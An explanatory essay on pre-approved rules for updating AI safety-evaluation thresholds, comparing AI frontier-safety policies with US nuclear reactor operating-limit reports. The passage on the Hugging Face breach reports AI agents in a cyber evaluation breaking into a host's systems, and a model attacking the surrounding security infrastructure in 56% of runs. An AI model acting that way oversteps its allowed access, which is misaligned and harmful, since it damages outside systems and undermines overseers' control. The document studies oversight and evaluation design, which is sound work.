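# Pre-approved rules for updating AI safety-evaluation thresholds

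## What evaluation thresholds do and why they go out of date

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to do so. Testers may give a model forty hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or check whether it can help a beginner get past the laboratory mistakes that usually stop an attempt to grow a pathogen. A score alone doesn't require anyone to act, so an evaluation threshold sets the result at which a stated duty begins, such as adding safeguards, withholding the model or telling a regulator.

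AI developers have written thresholds into their own safety policies, and legislators have put a few comparable limits into law. Both kinds go out of date because models, tests and knowledge of the risks can all change within months. One way to keep a threshold current is a standing update rule. An approving body (the regulator or an organisation it has authorised) agrees in advance to a method for changing the threshold, and the developer may then make changes within set bounds without a new approval for each. Regulators of nuclear reactors, medical devices and banks already use such arrangements.

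### A threshold from a company and a limit from a law

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides what protections a dangerous model needs. It sets a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

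That definition contains no score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, which are results that suggest a model may have reached the level the definition describes. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has reached that level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as attacks by human experts. The company's leadership then decides. A test score therefore prompts a review, but the duty begins only when people judge that the model has reached the level. Any formula for updating the scores would be adjusting a stand-in for a written definition that people can read in more than one way.

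OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in the summer of 2026, when it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, including a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and monitoring of all use of the model as an agent. After more testing, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold. By then, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. General release followed on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

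According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may mistake users' legitimate activity for misuse and stop it, even in work unrelated to security. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Effects this large give a developer good reason to care where the threshold is set.

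The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses a threshold based on training compute. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, though it may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Strictly, this is not an evaluation threshold, since a model can cross it without being tested. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training ends. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested very large training compute as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous. They expected regulators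 to refine the scope later, because good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

### Four things that can change

When people say that a threshold changed, they may mean that any of four things changed. The first is the safety goal, which is the level of protection the threshold is meant to provide. The second is the approved method, which is the documented set of tests, data and calculations that must be used to set a new value. The third is the test itself, which is a set of tasks and the way they are scored, and the fourth is the threshold value, which is the number.

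An invented case shows the difference between them. Suppose the goal is that no amateur should be able to use a model to break into systems they couldn't break into without it. In a trial, amateurs begin to succeed with help from models that solve 24 of 40 test tasks. The approved method subtracts a safety margin of four, so the threshold value is 20. If a model scores 20 or higher, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it. A new model solves 18 tasks, so the developer may release it. Each row below makes one change to this original case, though changing the method also changes the threshold value.

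| What changes | The change | Effect on the model that solved 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold value | A second trial, run by the same method, puts the start of amateur success at 21 tasks, so the value falls to 17 | The duty begins |
| Approved method | The margin grows from four tasks to eight, so the same trial gives 16 | The duty begins, and every later value will be four tasks lower than under the old method |
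| Test | Testers repair ten tasks whose scoring had rejected correct answers, and the model now solves 23 | The duty begins, although the model is no more dangerous than before |
| Safety goal | Protection extends to attacks by professional criminals | Unknown, because the trial covered only amateurs |

The figure of 24 came from the old tasks, so a value of 20 has no clear meaning on the repaired test until someone runs the trial's models on it too. If the models that marked the boundary at 24 now solve 30, the equivalent value is 26, and the developer may release the model that solved 23 after all. All of these changes tighten the threshold, so that a duty begins earlier, but each could as easily loosen it and delay the duty.

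Policies often state their goal too vaguely for anyone to check a new threshold value against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them.

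### Why a fixed value ages

Tests become saturated, meaning that models solve nearly everything in them and the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly this can happen, although it is not a safety test and does not measure how dangerous a model is. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

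The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems and is part of a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors at that rate could have made the early models' scores understate their ability, but they cannot account for most of a rise of more than ninety points.

The same thing has happened to a test of a dangerous skill. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination), so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Astra clearly beat its predecessor on these too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. If a legal duty had begun at, say,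 70% on the original test, Astra would have triggered it, but a regulator could not have judged from the score how far the model's ability exceeded that threshold. To assess that, OpenAI turned to experts, who watched the model take over a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

It also becomes harder to show that a model is below a threshold as the model approaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that this was getting harder to conclude confidently and that the assessments it needed were more subjective than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026).

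Thresholds also go out of date because people get better at drawing out what a model can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes the choice of prompts, tools and number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five. If its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An attacker who can recognise a success benefits from that higher rate, even though the model has not changed. A threshold value set when testers allowed one attempt will therefore be too high once attackers routinely make ten. Anthropic has admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, including repeated attempts and prompting a model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model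 may later be able to do.

Compute limits have a similar problem. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A model can then stay under a fixed training limit while doing what only larger models once did.

New evidence about real harm can also raise or lower a threshold. The revision log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a loosening in October 2024. The company had treated a model's ability to copy and sustain itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It came to think that the levels of this ability it had first considered did not require them, so it made the ability a trigger for further testing instead.

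In 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the incident to build a test of whether a model that faces very hard tasks will attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. ExploitBench would not have revealed this behavior, because it measures what a model can do when asked. For the worst harms, there may be no incident to learn from, so a threshold will rest on trials and threat models that later work can overturn.

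Some thresholds use a fixed baseline year to prevent drift. OpenAI measures how much a model would help someone trying to make a bioweapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved forward each year, each new model would be compared with earlier models, and the help it added would look smaller. The threshold's requirements would then take effect later without anyone deciding to loosen them.

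### Four ways to change a threshold

Under a standing update rule, the approving body in the invented case would approve the trial, the margin of four tasks and a permitted range for the value, perhaps 14 to 24. If a second trial gave 17, the developer would record the change and its derivation, then apply the new value. If a later trial gave 27, the developer would have to stop and ask the approving body. The developer could not change the safety goal. The approving body would not have to review each change, but it would be trusting a method whose mistakes will recur in every update.

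Case-by-case approval avoids that risk, because the approving body reviews and consents to each change separately. But this takes time, and the tests may need to change before approval comes. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for its Board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold.

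That experience counts against case-by-case approval, but it also poses a problem for standing update rules. Such rules depend on a method that outlasts the individual tests, and Anthropic reported that specific methods could also become outdated. In the same revision, it dropped a fixed share of compute for elicitation and a fixed sixfold safety buffer.

The fastest and least constrained way to update a threshold is for the developer to rewrite its own policy, since it can change the goal along with the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. At Anthropic, the Board must approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes a log of them. Developers don't need a regulator's agreement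 to make such changes. California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the developer still writes the framework, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation.

Amending the law binds every developer at once, after public debate, but it is slow. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to saturation in fourteen months. Changing one number can take less time than passing a whole statute, and the Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold without reopening the text. Because legislation is slow, Anderljung and colleagues wanted the processes for setting safety standards to allow rapid iteration.

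InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits can move as confidence in safety techniques grows, and in that respect the proposal resembles a standing update rule. The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, so there is no approving body yet to hold anyone to the method.

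## Deciding whether a standing update rule is justified

A standing update rule takes more work to set up than a single approval, because the approving body has to judge how a method will behave on results nobody has seen yet, rather than review one result at a time. The extra work makes sense if the threshold will need several changes and the method is good enough to produce them without a reviewer. Many AI thresholds will need several changes, but far fewer have a method that good.

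### What advance approval saves

In the invented case above, a hacking test had a threshold of 20 tasks out of 40, and a second trial gave a lower value of 17. Suppose the approving body needs six months to approve the change. Until then the threshold stays at 20, so the developer may release the model that solved 18 tasks without extra safeguards, even though the new trial places that model inside the safety margin. Under a standing update rule, the lower value applies as soon as the developer has derived it. A cautious developer could adopt the lower value voluntarily while waiting, so the rule adds protection only if it requires the developer to tighten the threshold.

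The rule also saves review effort, though not immediately. Let *c* be the work of reviewing one change separately, *M* the work of approving the method, and *a* the work of checking one update made under it. Over *n* changes, the rule takes *M* + *na* and separate reviews take *nc*, so the rule takes less work once *n* exceeds *M*/(*c* − *a*). If a separate review takes six person-months, approving the method takes eighteen, and checking an update takes one, the rule starts to save effort overall at the fourth change. If the method fails after two changes, the approving body has used 20 person-months, when separate reviews would have taken 12.

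An approved method lets developers work out how a given trial result would change their duties and start building safeguards before the result is final. This matters when safeguards are as costly as OpenAI's new monitoring. If the method is public, outsiders can also object to it before anyone knows which developer it will favor.

But slower review also has value. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, describes how Congress responded. A 1938 law required evidence of safety and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and gave the FDA evidence from clinical trials of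 safety and effectiveness. Congress accepted a longer wait in return for better evidence. A standing update rule removes the review of each change, so the approving body has to apply that scrutiny when it approves the method.

### How fast models change and how long reviews take

Epoch AI ranks models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward.

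Regulators of other dangerous products work to longer timetables. For years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aimed to finish most reactor licence amendments within a year. US law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application for a high-risk medical device, and makers of most moderate-risk devices must notify the agency 90 days before they start selling them. At Epoch AI's median pace, the leading AI model would change about twice during a 90-day review, three or four times in 180 days and seven times in a year.

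This comparison is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The device periods are for whole products, and a regulator might review one changed number much faster. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, and some of those increases are within the margin of error. It says several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

More importantly, a threshold can remain valid when a new model takes the lead. If the trial behind the value of 20 was sound, solving 20 tasks means the same thing whichever model does it. The value needs to change when someone finds errors in the test, learns how to get models to perform better on it, or runs a better trial. Rapid progress makes these events more likely and leaves less time to respond to them, but it doesn't mean that a threshold lasts only seven weeks.

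The available tests are also changing quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to those it tracks in June 2026 and another 13 by July 8, seven of which feed into the index. An approving body that had to consent to each new test separately would have many to review.

### The staff available for reviews

The European Commission's AI Office has a unit that checks how developers of the most capable models handle severe risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require access to models. Just before those powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico article, gives 37. The Commission claimed more than 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, according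 to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports 38 additional people joining the Office, but the number is so close to the others that they may be the same team.

The unit doesn't currently approve threshold changes, so case-by-case approval would be new work. At six person-months per change, as assumed above, 36 people could review 72 changes a year if they did nothing else. Ten developers who each changed four thresholds twice a year would submit 80.

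The AI Office's staff already have other work. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. One set covered the safety and security of models, and another went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people combined, and that about 40 more posts are expected during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the Office's own staff. It also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by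 2030.

A shortage of reviewers is a weaker argument for standing update rules than it first appears. Judging an update method in advance takes more skill than judging a single result, and a small team may lack that skill. An overworked approving body may also accept a poor method to avoid further reviews.

Gaps in leadership create a similar problem. The EU unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, and Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the top post at its American counterpart was vacant in November 2026. Thresholds could still change under a standing update rule while such a post was empty, but a body without a leader may be slow to withdraw a rule that has gone wrong.

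### Automatic and discretionary adaptation

Researchers who study regulation distinguish automatic adaptation, in which a formula set in advance changes the rule, from discretionary adaptation, in which officials look at new evidence and decide what to do. US Social Security pensions adapt automatically, rising each year with an index of consumer prices. Congress doesn't have to vote on each increase, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A standing update rule is closer to automatic adaptation. People still have to run the trials, but the approved method determines how the results change the value.

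The case for automatic updates rests largely on how often discretionary updates stall. Bennear and Wiener (2021) observe in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every US president since the 1970s has called for agencies to review their existing rules, yet progress has been slow. They attribute part of the slowness to a mismatch between the goals of these reviews and the institutions that conduct them. A review may aim to check that a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn something useful for other rules. A standing update rule mainly serves the first two aims. The approving body will learn little from it about regulating other thresholds unless someone collects and compares the results.

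Planned adaptation is a related idea in which a program revises its rules when relevant knowledge appears and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. Researchers who surveyed US regulation found only five such programs, including nationally prominent ones in air pollution, airplane safety and drug safety. For AI, producing that knowledge means that somebody must have a duty to pay for new trials. In the invented case, the value fell to 17 only because someone ran a second trial. Without it, the developer could have followed the rule and left the threshold at 20 for years.

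In his 2016 talk *Lessons of the Past*, Oye listed exemplary and cautionary cases. The exemplary cases include Dutch dikes, Japanese earthquake codes, American aviation safety and US limits on fine particles in the air. The cautionary cases include NASA's space shuttle and the American handling of trans fats and mad cow disease. Mad cow disease appears in both groups because Oye counts the European Union's response to it as a success.

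Several of these successes are better evidence for regular review than for a formula. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years, but officials then decide whether to change them. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, and the regulator decides whether to adopt them. Because both programs deliberately gather evidence, they are good precedents for requiring new trials, but they don't show that a developer can safely apply the results without further approval.

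Frequent changes to a threshold also create work for developers, who may have to rebuild safeguards they have just built around the old value. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* urges agencies to weigh the drawbacks of changing a rule as well as the benefits, and to consider designing rules that they can test and readjust.

### The objection that no method is ready

An approving body can responsibly approve a method in advance only if it has good reason to think the method works. For many AI risks, it may have no such reason. It needs evidence that test scores predict real-world harm and will still do so for models that haven't been built yet. Nobody can cause a pandemic to check such a prediction, whereas an engineer setting a pressure limit for a pipe can burst some pipes and measure the result.

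The objection also applies to ordinary approval, but less strongly. *Certified Safe* says the main challenges for licensing AI models include the need for specific requirements that a developer can show it has met, and for reliable experiments to show this. A case-by-case reviewer who lacks such experiments can still notice that a result looks odd, ask for attacks by human experts, or refuse approval, whereas the formula in a standing update rule will turn the same result into a new threshold value.

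Methods may also go out of date along with the tests, as Anthropic found. If a method lasts for only one or two updates, the approving body will spend more effort approving it than the method saves.

Better science would not remove every difficulty. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that value judgments often pass as technical methods. In her clearest example, GPT-6 Astra declined a task in a capability test, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling. OpenAI thereby accepted a risk of overestimating the model's ability in order to avoid underestimating it. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but notes that OpenAI was not required to present it as more than a technical matter.

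A choice like this can determine whether a duty begins. Suppose a model in the invented case completes 14 tasks, refuses six and fails the other 20. Its score is 20 if refusals count as successes, and the developer must add safeguards, but only 14 if they count as failures, and the developer may release it. More testing might show whether the model could have done the six tasks. While that is unknown, testing can't establish for the approving body whether it is worse to wrongly count refusals as successes or as failures.

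### Covering only the parts people understand

Defenders of standing update rules can reply that a rule can cover only the steps between test and harm that people understand, and send everything else back for separate approval. For instance, when testers repair a faulty test, the approving body could allow the developer to convert the old threshold value as in the invented case, by running a fixed set of models (anchor models) on both versions. The developer would make no new claim about how much hacking ability is dangerous.

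Epoch AI's index offers some support for this reply. Epoch AI regularly adds benchmarks and recalculates the scores, and it finds that the ranking of models rarely changes much. So a method can outlast the individual tests it uses. But a threshold needs dependable scores as well as a stable ranking. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at about 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 170. That 12-point interval equals nearly ten months of progress at the recent rate. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than individual scores, but if a legal duty began at a score of 165, it would be unclear whether the duty applied to this model.

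Martino Lena's point about value judgments is also a weaker objection to a narrow rule. The approving body can decide once how to count refusals and publish that decision as part of the approved method. The decision will still be a value judgment, but the developer can no longer make it quietly after seeing the results. Martino Lena wants regulators to require disclosure of such choices at named steps, and an approved method could be one place to record them.

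The reply therefore succeeds, but it makes the rule less useful. Converting scores between versions of a test is a recurring task that doesn't need a full review each time. But the slowest and most important question is usually how much ability is dangerous, and under a narrow rule the approving body still has to answer it. A conversion can also fail when the anchor models solve nearly every task on one of the tests, because their scores then provide little information about stronger models. A narrow rule should save the approving body routine work, but the body should not cut its expert staff in return.

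### Conditions for a suitable threshold

A standing update rule needs a method that has been validated against cases where the right answer is known. A committee's confidence in the method is not enough. To validate a conversion between tests, the approving body could keep a few models out of the anchor set, predict their scores on the new test, and then run them on it to measure the error. To validate a method that sets the danger level itself, the body would need similar results from repeated trials with human participants.

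The changes a standing rule covers should recur often enough to justify the work of approving it, and they should resemble one another. Ten corrections to the scoring of one kind of hacking test are good evidence about the eleventh, but not about what to do when models start finding flaws in a new kind of system.

An outsider should be able to check the result. This is easy when the result is calculated from published scores, but often the checker will need access to the models, the test tasks and the raw results. Publishing the details of a biological test could help an attacker, so the approving body would have to rely on evaluators with clearance. Lawfare's point about how few qualified evaluators exist is especially relevant here.

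Finally, somebody must be able to reverse an error before it does serious harm, which depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers a report to the regulator, the developer can file the report late. If it triggers safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add them after release, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone can use to run it), an order to withdraw the model won't remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

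Tightening a threshold by mistake is generally easier to reverse than loosening one by mistake, although it still costs money and delays useful work. An approving body may therefore reasonably let a rule tighten a threshold on evidence that would not justify loosening it.

| Proposed change | How it meets the conditions | Suitable for a standing update rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a value after testers repair or replace part of a test | Recurs, and outsiders can rerun the anchor models if they remain available | Yes, within the range of scores where someone has validated the conversion |
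| Allowing for more attempts per task | Testers can measure the effect directly | Yes, while the tasks and tools stay similar |
| Adjusting a compute limit that triggers notification | Arithmetic is easy to check and late reports are possible, but compute is a weak guide to danger | Yes, if crossing the limit leads only to reporting and further tests |
| Resetting a hacking threshold after a new trial with people | Trials can recur, but validation needs several with consistent results | Only after such a series, and for tightening first |
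| Resetting a biological-weapons threshold | Few outsiders can check it, no one can test it against real attacks, and mistakes may be irreversible | No for loosening; possibly for tightening |
| Changing the definition of dangerous AI research ability | Depends on expert judgment about a new kind of risk | No |

The same dangerous skill can appear in more than one row. For cybersecurity, an approving body might let a developer use a formula to convert scores to a repaired test's scale, but decide for itself what counts as Critical. Automated AI research is harder still, because even the assessments rely heavily on subjective judgment, and nobody has yet managed to write down a calculation that an approving body could approve.

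## Separating what may change from what stays fixed: reactor operating limits

Reactor engineers have methods for calculating operating limits that a regulator can approve in advance. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built on these methods to create the closest precedent to a standing update rule. The reactor's license still requires the operator to obey the limit, but the operator may change the number using a method the NRC has approved.

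### Why the limits changed with the fuel

A reactor shuts down every year or two so the operator can replace some of its fuel. The new fuel changes how power is distributed through the core, which affects the limits for safe operation, such as how far the control rods may be inserted while the reactor runs. These limits used to be written into the plant's technical specifications, the part of its license that sets conditions for operation. The operator therefore had to amend the license to change them, generally once every fuel cycle.

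Operators calculated the new limits using methods the NRC had already approved, so agency staff mainly checked that an operator had used the approved method and stayed within the plant's safety analysis, a study of how the plant would behave in an accident. In Generic Letter 88-16, *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (1988), the NRC called this work an unnecessary burden on itself and operators, and told every operator how to avoid it.

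### Three changes to the license

An operator that wanted to stop asking needed one more amendment. The NRC supplied model wording and promised a quick review to anyone who followed it. The amendment made three changes:

1. It defined a new document, the Core Operating Limits Report, which gives the current limits for one reactor during one fuel cycle.
2. It required the operator to set the limits before each cycle, using only methods that the NRC had approved and that the license identified by title, number and date. The results had to meet every applicable limit in the safety analysis. The operator also had to send the NRC each report, and any revision during the cycle, as soon as it came out.
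3. It rewrote the individual operating rules. A rule that had contained a number or a curve now required the operator to stay within the limit given in the report.

These changes depend on one another. The report has legal force only because the operating rules refer to it, and the operator can't choose convenient numbers because the license names the methods for calculating them. The NRC receives the report for information and doesn't approve it before the reactor runs, but staff can track the numbers from cycle to cycle.

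NRC staff considered staying within the limits essential to safety, so that duty had to remain in the license. But they concluded that an operator could change the numbers without affecting safety if it used an approved method and met the criteria in the safety analysis. Federal rules require a license to specify the lowest acceptable level of performance, and the staff believed that naming the method and the criteria would satisfy this requirement just as printing the number would.

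### The trial at Oconee

Duke Power proposed the arrangement in September 1987 for its three reactors at Oconee, in South Carolina. It asked the NRC to approve the idea and the wording, not the limits for any particular fuel load. According to the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment Nos. 172, 172, and 169 to Facility Operating Licenses* (1989), the amendments took effect on January 26, 1989, almost 17 months later, after Duke had supplemented its proposal three times. By then the NRC had already offered the arrangement to the whole industry in Generic Letter 88-16. The Oconee application therefore tested whether the NRC could write and justify such a rule, but the agency didn't wait for years of operating experience before offering it to others.

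Duke used the arrangement for two groups of limits. One restricted how far operators could insert the control rods at each power level, and the other restricted how unequal the power could be between the top and bottom of the core. Fifteen figures disappeared from the license as a result. The NRC justified the choice with four characteristics that these limits shared:

- The safety analysis assumes the limit or produces it, so a plant that went beyond the limit would be in a condition nobody had analyzed.
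- The value usually changes with each cycle.
- The NRC has approved the method of calculation for use at that plant.
- The calculation is usually complex, and NRC reviewers mostly compared the result with earlier cycles and other plants, sometimes adding an independent calculation.

In most cases the reviewers were not repeating the calculation, so the NRC gave up less by dropping the review than it might appear, even though a complex calculation offers more chances for error. The NRC also limited the arrangement to values that varied only slightly from cycle to cycle. Changes to other parts of the technical specifications still needed an ordinary amendment.

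The change reduced operators' paperwork and also let them loosen some limits without changing the safety criteria. The NRC noted that operators could calculate limits for the fuel they actually had, instead of running their plants under restrictive limits meant to cover a range of conditions. An approving body for AI should expect developers to use a standing update rule to loosen some thresholds too.

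### One limit, from criterion to number

Control rods slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, and dropping them fully into the core stops the reactor. A rod already halfway in has less stopping power left, so the reactor must run with most of its rods well out. The 1989 license required Duke to keep the regulating rods, which adjust the reactor's power, within the limits in the Core Operating Limits Report. If the rods went outside those limits, staff had to start correcting their position immediately and finish within two hours.

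The limits had to satisfy the strictest of three criteria. The first, the shutdown margin, required that even with the most effective rod stuck fully out, the others could leave the chain reaction more than 1% short of sustaining itself. The second restricted how much the reaction could speed up if an accident threw a rod out of the core. The third required local power peaks to be low enough for the emergency cooling system to protect the fuel. Duke had to calculate the limits using two named documents on reload design, from April 1984 and October 1985.

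Duke Energy's *Core Operating Limits Report (COLR)* (2013) gives the numbers for a later fuel load in Oconee's Unit 1. The company describes the position of the regulating rods with an index, the sum of the percentages by which three groups of rods are out of the core. An index of 300 means all three groups are fully out. At full power, with four coolant pumps running and every rod working, the shutdown margin requires an index of at least 221.5. At that limit, one group is fully out, the next is about 98% out and the last about 23% out. At 48% power, the index may fall to 141.5. If one rod doesn't work, the full-power limit rises to 281.5, because the other rods must make up for it.

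Suppose the next fuel load makes the rods slightly less effective, and the approved method gives a limit of 225. Duke would put 225 in its next report to the NRC, and the operators would keep the rods a little farther out. If the method gave 218 instead, the operators could insert the rods a little farther than before. Neither change would need an amendment, and the required margin would still be 1%. Duke would need approval to use a new method, and under the 1989 license it would also have needed an amendment to accept a margin of 0.8%.

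By 2013, however, the 1% figure had also moved from the license to the report. Duke had asked to move further limits as early as 1991, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment Nos. 191, 191 and 188 to Facility Operating Licenses*. Duke still can't simply choose a lower shutdown margin, because the safety analysis constrains it, but the figure no longer appears in the license. An approving body could similarly allow more and more of a threshold to change, with a good reason at each step, so it should list what must stay fixed as well as what may change.

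Unit 1's report went through ten versions between April 2005 and April 2013, covering six fuel loads. Four of them came between September and November 2009. In 2013, Duke Energy revised the reports for all three reactors to make its analysis of accidents in which coolant escapes through a small break more cautious. The arrangement can therefore speed up safety corrections as well as routine updates.

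### A simpler sum for boiling-water reactors

Operators of boiling-water reactors watch the critical power ratio, which is the power at which a fuel bundle's cooling would begin to fail, divided by the bundle's actual power. Gulf States Utilities (1989) explained how it calculated the limit on this ratio when it applied to use the new arrangement at its River Bend plant in Louisiana. The license contained a safety limit of 1.07 for normal running with two recirculation loops. The company analyzed the disturbances it could expect during operation, found the one that would lower the ratio most, and added that drop to the safety limit:

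operating limit = safety limit + largest drop in the ratio

The operating limit is the safety limit of 1.07 plus the amount by which the worst disturbance would lower the ratio. If that drop is 0.20, for instance, the operating limit is 1.27. If a new fuel load increases the drop to 0.24, the operating limit becomes 1.31. The NRC describes the same sum for boiling-water reactors in general. Only the operating limit moves to the report, while the safety limit stays in the license.

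The new arrangement also let Gulf States Utilities use more recent data. The company expected to start some of its calculations for a new fuel load about six months later than before, when it would know more about how the current load was performing.

An operator can also change the safety limit, but it must request an amendment. The NRC received one such request based on a 2018 industry proposal. The old limit ensured that 99.9% of fuel rods would not be susceptible to a loss of proper cooling. The new one would give a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that no rod would be susceptible. Recalculating the limit under the existing method would not have been enough, because the request changed what the limit guaranteed as well as its value and how it was calculated.

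### The extension in 2007

The NRC later extended the arrangement to the pressure, temperature and flow of cooling water in pressurized-water reactors built by Combustion Engineering. Limits on these quantities help prevent a film of steam from forming on the fuel rods and trapping heat. An industry task force proposed the change, known as TSTF-487, in June 2005, and the NRC published its *Notice of Availability of Model Safety Evaluation and Model License Amendment Request* in 2007. Each plant still had to apply for its own amendment, with public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the NRC had already prepared most of the evaluation. Staff would reject an application under this faster process if it differed significantly from the model.

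NRC staff wanted the license to include a sentence stating that operators must calculate the limits for a reactor running at its rated power, the highest steady power its license allows. The task force objected that existing regulations already required this and that the proposed wording was unclear, and the two sides settled on a revised sentence. If new limits can't support rated power, the operator has to request a license amendment that lowers the rated power or restricts the plant to a lower power.

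This sentence stops an operator from obtaining acceptable limits by quietly assuming that the reactor runs at lower power. AI evaluations need similar fixed conditions. A developer could make a model look less capable by testing it with fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will have. An approving body should therefore specify the number of attempts and the tools before it lets the developer calculate a threshold.

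### Who may apply an approved method

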